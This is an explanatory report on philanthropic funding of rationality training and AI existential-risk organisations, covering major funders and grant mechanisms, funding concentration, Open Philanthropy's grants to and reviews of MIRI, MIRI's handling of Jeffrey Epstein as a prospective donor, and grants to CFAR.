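# Philanthropic funding of rationality training and existential-risk organisations

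## Who the funders and recipients are, and how a grant is made

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence that people cannot control. A few wealthy donors, most of whom made their money in technology, have paid for much of the research on these risks. Many of the same donors have also paid for rationality training, which consists of courses and workshops that teach people to notice biases, form better beliefs and make better decisions.

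Rationality training and existential-risk work share donors because they grew out of the same community. In the late 2000s, writers on the blog LessWrong argued that people could learn to reason better and that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Some of their readers became researchers, workshop teachers or donors. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, later brought in more people and far more money.

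The main recipient of funding for rationality training is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that runs workshops lasting several days. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, is closely related to it. The existential-risk organisations are more varied. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did theoretical work on AI, the Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes its own grants, and institutes at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge studied a range of risks. Most newer groups do AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The people who came up through that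 effort found jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

### Why so few others paid

The largest funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) described the gaps that markets and governments leave. Governments answer mainly to their own voters, and even a large country gets only a small share of the worldwide benefit from research it funds, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Companies at the frontier of AI or biotechnology benefit quickly from progress, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne mostly by other people. Private donors usually give to causes they have experienced in their own lives, which excludes human extinction.

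Results are also hard to show. A charity that removes lead from paint can measure lead in children's blood, but one that lowers the chance of a global catastrophe has no comparable measure. For grants of this kind, Coefficient Giving relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking than on formal estimates of cost-effectiveness.

Although this account comes from an organisation whose business is advising philanthropists, its reasoning about existential risk is ordinary economics and holds up reasonably well. The reasoning applies less well to rationality training, because most of the benefit of a good workshop goes to the person who attends, who can pay a fee. A donor needs some further reason to subsidise attendance, such as a belief that participants will go on to do important work for others.

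Governments have recently begun to fund AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for public grantmaking, lists AI Forge, an American programme in which the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. It also lists the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million whose backers also include philanthropic funders and AI companies.

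### The main funders

The bulletin's figures for AI safety, as they stood on 1 November 2026, appear below. Many are the compiler's best guesses from public information.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250m |
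| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform that several donors share | none | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast-moving fund with several donors | about $15m | $40m |
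| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | almost none | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant programme of the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10m |
| Manifund | Open grantmaking platform | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m |

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other long-standing donor besides Tuna and Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised much of his giving since 2019, using an algorithm to combine the judgments of part-time evaluators. Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly moves money by advising rich people on where to give. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and no single donor dominates its pool. The OpenAI Foundation is the largest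 newcomer, but by November 2026 it had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June.

Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made large gifts to the Future of Life Institute. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for a fund that made grants very quickly in 2022, until the exchange failed.

The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been around for a long time, and that the fame of AI had not yet produced many new donors. That may change. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

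### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, a foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna started in 2011. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Good Ventures then partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organisation as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures.

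Coefficient Giving's staff find most grant recipients through their own research. One grantmaker leads the investigation. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that, under rules adopted to speed up the process, a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. The organisation recommends the grant, and Good Ventures usually supplies the money. In one case, Coefficient Giving took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute.

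The staff therefore have wide discretion over individual grants, within limits that the couple providing the money can set. The couple used that power in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025), a forum post about the new name, acknowledges that the staff accept some departure from what they would consider "abstractly optimal by our lights".

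Open Philanthropy changed its name on 18 November 2025 for two reasons. Journalists had confused it with OpenAI, and applicants had confused it with the Open Society Foundations. It also wanted to serve more donors, so it turned its programme areas into funds that others could join. It had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. However, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that this outside money, more than $300 million over two years, had gone mostly to global health. The donors behind its existential-risk grants therefore remained much the same.

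### Forms of gift, and who decides

A project grant pays for a defined piece of work, so the funder helps choose the question as well as the recipient. In October 2026 Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. The foundation, working with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million and listed the kinds of project it wanted and what it would not fund. It set the topic, but applicants could propose their own methods.

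General support gives the recipient much more freedom to spend the money on anything within its mission. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in general support over three years. The funder makes its main decision at the start and again at renewal, and the recipient's managers set the priorities in between.

In a matching pledge, a donor promises money on condition that others give too. For example, Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if other funders put in $10 million. Such a pledge gives other donors a reason to favour the recipient that the pledging donor has already picked.

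In regranting, a donor gives someone else a budget to hand out at that person's discretion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants outside its main rounds. The donor still picks the regrantors, so if they all share similar views, regranting delegates the work without adding much range of opinion. Lightcone Commons offers a variant in which funders can defer to evaluators, split a grant with one another, and join or leave at any time.

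An endowment-sized gift, such as the one Buterin made to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, can fund the recipient for years. If the gift has no conditions, the recipient's board decides how to use it and the donor has little leverage afterwards. A large fixed-term grant leaves the funder with more leverage, because the recipient may need further funding when it ends. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, but that money was for two years, and the laboratory will presumably want more after that.

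The last form is the donor-advised fund, an account that a donor opens at a public charity. The donor gives up the money permanently and takes the tax deduction immediately, then advises the charity where to send the money, perhaps years later. The charity has the legal right to decide, but it nearly always follows the donor's advice. The public often cannot find out which donor recommended a grant.

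### Four ways a funder can shape an agenda

The most basic way funders influence research agendas is by choosing which organisations to support. If they support groups that study AI and pass over groups that study nuclear war, the field moves towards AI without any researcher changing their mind. This effect is unusually strong here because so many funders look for recipients themselves. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Coefficient Giving also helps to create groups it thinks should exist. Its Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026, gives founders a list of initiatives it wants and offers sums from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

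Grant conditions are relatively easy to document because they are written down. In its 2026 call, the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, required recipients to release all funded work as open source and capped overheads at 10%. It also strongly preferred applicants who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hubs. These terms affect who applies and which projects make sense, though none of them requires a particular research finding.

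Applicants can also anticipate what a funder wants. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. A group with two good ideas, only one of which is on that list, will probably submit that one, leaving no record of the other. This makes anticipation hard to prove. A close match between a donor's opinions and a recipient's work is weak evidence, since a donor who simply picked like-minded people would produce the same match. It is more useful to know whether the recipient held its views before the money was in prospect, or to have testimony from people who dropped a project because they expected a refusal.

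Finally, funders can stop giving. Some make an exit grant, a last payment that gives the recipient time to find a replacement, but a group that relied on one donor may still have to close programmes. A donor's fortune can also shrink for reasons unrelated to any recipient. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth exposed to AI companies, and he asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) what an 80% fall in those companies' value would do. If he is right about their exposure, a crash would hit several apparently separate funders at once.

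### Measuring concentration

The harm a funder's departure does depends on funding concentration, the share of an organisation's or a field's income that comes from its largest funder or funders. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture and a critic of the groups whose funding she counts, has made the best-known attempts to total the money. In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's alarm about AI, she put the total at half a billion dollars since 2014. By November 2025 her figure was more than $1 billion, according to Fortune (2025), and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, was citing her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

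Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion, of which $2.034 billion (71%) comes from Coefficient Giving. The total combines grants already made with transfers between funders, recommendations and projections. A dollar can be counted twice when one funder pays another, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants. Recommendations can change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cut the total for its main 2026 round from $64.58 million to $63.13 million within weeks of announcing it. Projected funding may never arrive. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund's compiler found no sign of the money.

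Removing unpaid money from the map can raise or lower Coefficient Giving's share. Let *a* be the unpaid part of Coefficient Giving's total and *b* the unpaid part of everyone else's, in billions of dollars. Its share of the money already paid is then (2.034 − *a*) ÷ (2.879 − *a* − *b*). If $500 million is unpaid, the share falls to 64% if all of that is Coefficient Giving's and rises to 85% if it all belongs to the other funders.

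Manifund's figures suggest that counting only past giving makes the field look more concentrated. For 2025, a completed year, they total about $566 million, and Coefficient Giving's $409 million is 72% of that. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54%, although its own giving more than doubles. The drop is mostly due to other funders' plans. Without the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, the share would be 62%. The 2025 total is imperfect because it includes commitments and recommendations as well as cash, and it omits Astralis, which had deployed just over $30 million in its first 18 months. Even if all of that fell in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would be 69%.

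Some people cite much larger totals. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, claimed in 2026 that a network around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the *New York Post*'s presentation of that claim deceptive. AI grants alone seem unlikely to reach that sum. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $7 billion since 2014 to all its causes, including malaria and farm animals, and it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

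The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, agrees that the field needs more donors. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before it changed its name, argued that a wider base would make the field more resilient and let researchers explore more directions. Some recipients already have several large funders. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. In 2025 the money from these three came from separate fortunes. In the 2026 main round, however, Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63.13 million, so a group with the same three supporters today would depend on him through both that fund and Coefficient Giving.

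## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: funding research the funder doubted

For its first 16 years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was funded mainly by individuals. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose staff wrote about the dangers of advanced AI and helped to run a conference called the Singularity Summit. It did not make technical research its main work until 2013, when it took its present name. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists total gifts of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, the charity of the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and $1,631,447 from Jaan Tallinn, counting matching funds. About a third of Tallinn's total came after October 2025. Smaller donors mattered too. Nate Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, reported that the summer appeal that year raised $631,957 from 263 donors. MIRI's whole income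 for the year was about $1.6 million.

Open Philanthropy's staff argued with MIRI for years before they funded it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, published a critique of the institute in 2012, and the two sides went on to debate MIRI's strategy and existential risk in general. Open Philanthropy says these conversations helped it decide to investigate AI risk and eventually to make it a focus area.

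### The 2016 review

MIRI's work was hard to judge because few outsiders knew the subject. In its research programme, Agent Foundations, MIRI looked for the mathematics that a safe and very capable AI would need, before anyone knew how to build one. In *What MIRI does, and why*, an email to a prospective donor, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) explained the reasoning with an example from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that could play the game given unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky argued that people who cannot describe a solution even with unlimited computing power are confused about the problem. Nobody could yet describe, even in principle, a superintelligent program that would carry out one limited task and then stop, without doing enormous damage.

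The work that Open Philanthropy examined dealt mostly with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, such as whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 9. One paper dealt with reflective reasoning, in which a system reasons about computations like its own. An AI that improves itself needs grounds to trust its successor. MIRI had difficulty providing them because, for reasons related to Kurt Gödel's theorems, a logical system that can prove that everything it proves is true usually contradicts itself.

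The review was in effect a test of whether outsiders could assess such work. MIRI submitted four papers and one unpublished result from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, both to learn what another hire would contribute and to avoid papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers reviewed each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous, gave outside opinions on the papers' technical quality. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

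The advisers concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, with less confidence, that Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund. Reviewers mostly thought the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper on reflective reasoning was an exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data.

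MIRI had predicted that outside reviewers would be unimpressed. Soares put the chance that they would rate one paper good on its own at 8%, and the chance for another at 20%. MIRI expected the same reaction whether or not it had made real progress, because the reviewers would not have time for enough discussion. If that is right, the bad reviews are only weak evidence that MIRI had not made progress. Suppose that reviewers would dislike the papers 90% of the time if MIRI had made progress and 95% of the time if it had not. A funder who started at even odds would still put the chance of progress at about 49% after a bad review.

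But a group whose work really was poor could make the same prediction and offer the same excuse. Open Philanthropy knew about the prediction in advance but could not think of a compelling alternative test. It had already talked at length with MIRI's staff and with others who worked on AI safety.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Instead it gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. Its staff thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose an amount that would "most accurately signal" their view that MIRI had substantial value but had not earned full funding.

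The staff's main argument for funding MIRI was that their doubts about its research might be wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when hardly anyone else did. Christiano, who had thought about such questions for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about its work. If the research was better than it looked, a gift could do a lot of good, since traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. The staff also valued MIRI's pessimism about standard safety methods, because they wanted someone in the field to look for ways those methods could fail. MIRI had also just begun a second research programme, on machine learning, that might turn out better than the first.

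Other reasons for the funding had little to do with the quality of the theorems. MIRI had been writing in depth since at least 2001 about value alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values, and the advisers agreed that this deserved some reward. MIRI had also inspired other researchers and given early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops later helped MIRI recruit. Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, so some of the money compensated MIRI for taking part.

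The argument from uncertainty is reasonable for a funder with a lot of money and few places to spend it, but it would justify a grant to almost any unusual group working on an important problem. Open Philanthropy limited the risk by keeping the grant small and planning a deeper reassessment in two years, when it would probably require a stronger case for the research, impressive results from the machine-learning work or some other new benefit.

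The funder also feared that MIRI could do harm. Its staff believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI.

The grant may have reduced other donations to MIRI, but the evidence for this is weak. MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser brought in $589,248 against a target of $750,000. Before it closed, Yudkowsky worried that donors had heard about the $500,000 grant and decided MIRI needed less from them. Some may also have read the review and lost confidence. But MIRI was trying out an earlier season for the fundraiser, which may explain the shortfall, and donors made up the difference in November and December.

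### Larger grants, less scrutiny

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, sooner than it had planned. It attributed the change largely to a very positive review of logical induction, the result from the 2016 review that MIRI had since released. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It improves as more mathematical facts are discovered, and it can make highly precise statements about its own probabilities. The new reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's work.

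Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but the case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable had grown stronger. Open Philanthropy had also made several more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

| Award | Amount | Term | Main basis for the amount |
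|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Technical review and staff judgment |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | New review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee vote |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee vote |

A new body, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, set the size of the last two grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes it as a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read material from the recipients and met to discuss it. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, with the option of saving part of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. If one of five members wanted MIRI to have $5 million and the other four wanted it to have nothing, MIRI would get $1 million, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing.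 Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgment.

Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because its staff had struggled to choose satisfactory grant sizes and did not think they understood these recipients well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of the recipients' funding it supplied. Staff also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how closely Open Philanthropy had investigated. Donors who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did were therefore relying on less evidence than they probably supposed. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022 and passed the work to its own grantmaking teams.

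Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons of the 2019 grant much as it had before, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) says the same of the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy seems to have gradually dropped the test it set in 2016. The favourable review of logical induction partly met that test, but the 2020 grant was 15 times the size of the first, and Open Philanthropy published nothing comparable to the 2016 review to support the larger grant.

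Good Ventures supplied $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2020) later noted that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership and that other funders had provided Delo's share. The grant and the money still due from 2019 came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

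Open Philanthropy gave MIRI almost nothing in the five years after the 2020 award. The four general grants, plus $150,000 (listed in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019)) for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work, add up to $14,756,250. In October 2025 MIRI put the total it had received from Open Philanthropy at $14,758,050, only $1,800 more. By the end of April 2026 the total had risen to $15,925,143.

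### Whether the review was fair

All four technical advisers had a stake in an approach different from MIRI's. When MIRI (2016) announced the first grant, it mentioned that the four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents in machine-learning systems, and that Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund related work. Amodei was at OpenAI and Olah at Google's AI laboratory, while Christiano and Steinhardt were at universities. Christiano soon joined OpenAI, and Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's communications, publicised an explanation of why Christiano and MIRI's researchers were pursuing different directions. The outside academics' reviews do not remove the worry about the advisers' stake, because Open Philanthropy used those reviews to judge progress and left the question of relevance to its advisers and staff.

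Still, the advisers' opinions were not what rivalry would predict. Christiano, who had a competing approach, was the adviser most favourable to MIRI. Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, spent far more time on its agenda than anyone else and was unconvinced. The academics also disliked most of what they read. The field was so small that anyone qualified to judge relevance had probably already chosen an approach, so a panel with no stake may not have existed.

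The verdict on progress has held up less well than the verdict on relevance. No outside academic saw logical induction during the review, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. The reviewers thought two of the papers pointed in unproductive directions. MIRI replied that those papers had led directly to logical induction, and a year later an eminent researcher admired the result. People who judge papers one at a time can easily miss this kind of progress.

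Events have mostly supported the advisers' doubts about the relevance of MIRI's research. Ten years later, the strongest AI systems are built with deep learning, which is largely the case in which the advisers expected the research to be least useful. MIRI itself moved away from technical research in about 2022. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one employee still called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That may well be true, but influence on how researchers talk about agency does not settle whether solving the problems in Agent Foundations would make advanced AI safer, which was the advisers' question.

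Duncan Sabien, another participant who works for MIRI, argued that the choice between deep learning and older methods had never been crucial to Yudkowsky's case. On this view, any AI capable enough to do what people most want from it would be extremely hard to make safe, and deep learning makes matters worse because nobody designs the system's inner workings. This is a fair defence of MIRI's warning but a weaker defence of its research programme, because the value of a safety technique depends a good deal on the kind of system people build.

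### Whether the agenda followed the money

MIRI does not seem to have changed its research to please Open Philanthropy. The most likely example of such a change is its machine-learning programme, which about half of its researchers chose to join. The programme fitted Open Philanthropy's view that safety research worked best when closely tied to current machine learning. But MIRI announced it in May 2016, before receiving the first grant, and the shift did not last. *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute republished, reported that research priorities had changed as four researchers joined full-time and two others, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, left. Taylor was the only staff member whom Open Philanthropy had credited with hands-on experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy still more than doubled its annual support a few months later.

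MIRI could keep this independence partly because investors in Ethereum liked its work. One gave $1.01 million in 2017, then its largest donation. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists, above Open Philanthropy, another anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021. The list appears to be in order of size, which would mean that person has given more than Open Philanthropy. Vitalik Buterin has given a further $5.4 million.

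Open Philanthropy's money did change the scale of the work. Its largest grant covered more than half of MIRI's expected budget in 2020 and 2021. During those years MIRI made an ambitious research push that the employee who praised Agent Foundations said "resulted in (essentially) nothing", though the employee still thought the bet was right. By then MIRI also kept new research private by default, for fear of speeding up the development of dangerous AI. This must have made the research even harder for a funder to assess.

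MIRI (2025) describes its more recent work as raising an alarm about the race to build AI far more capable than humans. The failure of its research push is a more plausible cause of this shift to advocacy than the loss of Open Philanthropy's funding, although the last grant ran out at about the same time. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, and *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) reported just over two years of reserves. Those reserves probably contained unspent money from several donors, so nobody can say whose money paid for the first years of advocacy.

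MIRI sought $6 million at the end of 2025 and raised $3,409,437, including a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 350 donors contributed, more than half of them new. Early in 2026, MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

Moskovitz's gift was larger than any single grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI's research. Someone who valued MIRI's warnings more than its technical research might well give in this way, and Open Philanthropy's staff had held roughly that view in 2016. But they had also thought that MIRI could do the most harm through its public communication.

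Some donors want more evidence before they fund this work. In the same discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, a prospective donor asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and what each had cost. The employee replied that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one, and that people who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less money. This approach helps keep funders from steering MIRI's agenda, but it also limits MIRI mostly to donors who already trust its staff.

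### Jeffrey Epstein and the vetting of donors

MIRI's contacts with the financier Jeffrey Epstein became the subject of a dispute in 2026, because a gift can improve the donor's reputation. Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution and to soliciting prostitution. He served about 13 months in custody and had to register as a sex offender.

In 2009 Epstein gave $50,000 to an open-source project. The Singularity Institute was the project's fiscal sponsor, meaning it extended its charitable status to the project so that donors could deduct their gifts from tax. Yudkowsky said in 2026 that nobody at the institute had noticed Epstein's name. The money was not for the institute itself, so its staff had not treated Epstein as a major donor.

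US Justice Department files document part of the next known contact, in October 2016. Epstein was the prospective donor to whom Yudkowsky sent the long explanation of MIRI's research. Yudkowsky also described MIRI's staff and finances. MIRI expected to spend $1.6 million that year and had raised $257,000 towards its $750,000 fundraising target, with 12 days left. Epstein asked when the fundraiser had begun, and Yudkowsky checked with Soares before answering. Epstein then asked whether Yudkowsky had been "clearing my name with him". Yudkowsky replied, "Nate knows you're Jeffrey E.", and explained that he ran unpublished information past Soares before sharing it.

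Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that Epstein had asked for a call during the fundraiser. According to Yudkowsky's notes, he tried to explain AI alignment and Epstein did not seem to understand much of it. Colleagues told him that Epstein then offered $300,000, and that MIRI's staff turned it down after looking into whether Epstein was guilty of serious wrongdoing or the victim of a witch-hunt. Yudkowsky warned that he was writing from memory and that MIRI had not approved his reply. If the figure is right, Epstein offered more than the whole fundraiser had brought in by 19 October.

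People disagreed in 2026 about how MIRI had described these events. In 2019 Bensinger wrote that Epstein had approached MIRI in 2016 looking for organisations to fund, and that MIRI had decided against pursuing the option. A critic on a community forum objected that this left out a real discussion with a man whose conviction was already public, and suggested that even talking to him had been a mistake. Someone else replied that deciding against an option implies having spent some time considering it.

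Bensinger's sentence is accurate about the outcome, but most readers would take it to mean a quick refusal and would not guess that MIRI's co-founder had sent Epstein a long explanation of its research and finances. It is unclear from the emails how much anyone at MIRI knew about the conviction at that point. Soares knew the name, and Epstein's remark about clearing it suggests that he, at least, expected his reputation to be a problem.

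Yudkowsky defended MIRI's decision to wait for an offer before looking into the donor because, he argued, checks take up senior staff's attention and few major donors use charity as cover for serious crimes. He thought professional law enforcement could investigate such people more efficiently than thousands of charities. Another participant argued that a criminal's gift can do real good, and that a recipient acts wrongly only if it sells its reputation in return.

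The argument about law enforcement is weak here because the police and courts had already done their part. By 2009 Epstein had a public conviction, and a charity only had to look it up. Even an informal check could work. Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* (2026) reports that an intermediary approached the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had never heard of Epstein, in 2010. Aaronson forwarded the message to his mother, who warned him off, and he declined. To Vima's *The Famous Names in the Latest Release of Epstein Files* reports that, according to the businessman Richard Branson's office, a check uncovered serious allegations after Epstein offered a charitable donation, and the donation was not accepted.

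It is harder to decide how large a gift should be before anyone checks the donor. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, told NPR that big universities often save their scrutiny for the biggest donors, whereas Epstein frequently gave relatively small amounts. MIRI's approach had the same weakness, and its staff missed Epstein when the amount was $50,000 but caught him when it was $300,000.

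An introduction from a respected person can also replace vetting. Semafor's *Science magazine founder courted Epstein for cash, emails show* reports that John Steele of the science magazine *Nautilus* sought as much as $1.2 million from Epstein. Steele had made little progress until Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary who backed the magazine, introduced them in 2017.

Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies philanthropy and democracy, would rely more on disclosure. He wants private universities to publish who gave, how much, and what the donor intended or required. He accepts that all money is tainted to some degree and that a donor who has served a sentence might give to atone, but he thinks institutions should weigh these matters in public. Disclosure would spread the work of checking among journalists, critics and other donors, which partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about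 the burden.

A similar rule would also be a serious change for a group like MIRI, which would have to name the Ethereum investor at the head of its donor list. Wealthy holders of cryptocurrency have ordinary reasons to want privacy, including the risk of theft, and some might stop giving. Without such a rule, outsiders have to trust that MIRI's staff have checked the person who may be its largest donor.

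## The Center for Applied Rationality: workshops paid for as recruitment

By January 2017, most of MIRI's staff had attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and many of them thought it had helped bring them to MIRI or made them more effective there. Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR in 2011 and now directs it, had worked on AI risk since 2008. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) recalls taking up the project at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people who worked on AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated. The founders wanted to develop and teach the art of rationality, and they hoped some of the people they taught would go on to work on the world's most important problems.

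A workshop lasts four and a half days. About 25 participants live in a large house with the instructors and volunteers, usually sharing bedrooms. They take classes, practise in pairs and talk through the evenings. In an exercise called goal factoring, people list the goals behind something they do and look for better ways to reach each one. A trigger-action plan ties a specific cue to a specific response. In double crux, two people who disagree search for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Participants also list problems in their own lives and spend much of the time working on them.

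CFAR ran about 60 retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020 and charged $3,900 for its standard workshop. Total attendance over its history is about 1,900, counting some people more than once.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy made seven grants to CFAR, worth $4,314,000 in total.

| Award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| By 2016 | $304,000 | American summer school (SPARC) |
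| 2016 | $1,035,000 | Management, workshops and a pilot European summer school |
| May 2017 | $340,000 | European summer school |
| January 2018 | $1,000,000 | General support for two years |
| 2018 | $560,000 | SPARC |
| 2020 | $375,000 | Exit grant |
| 2022 | $700,000 | SPARC |

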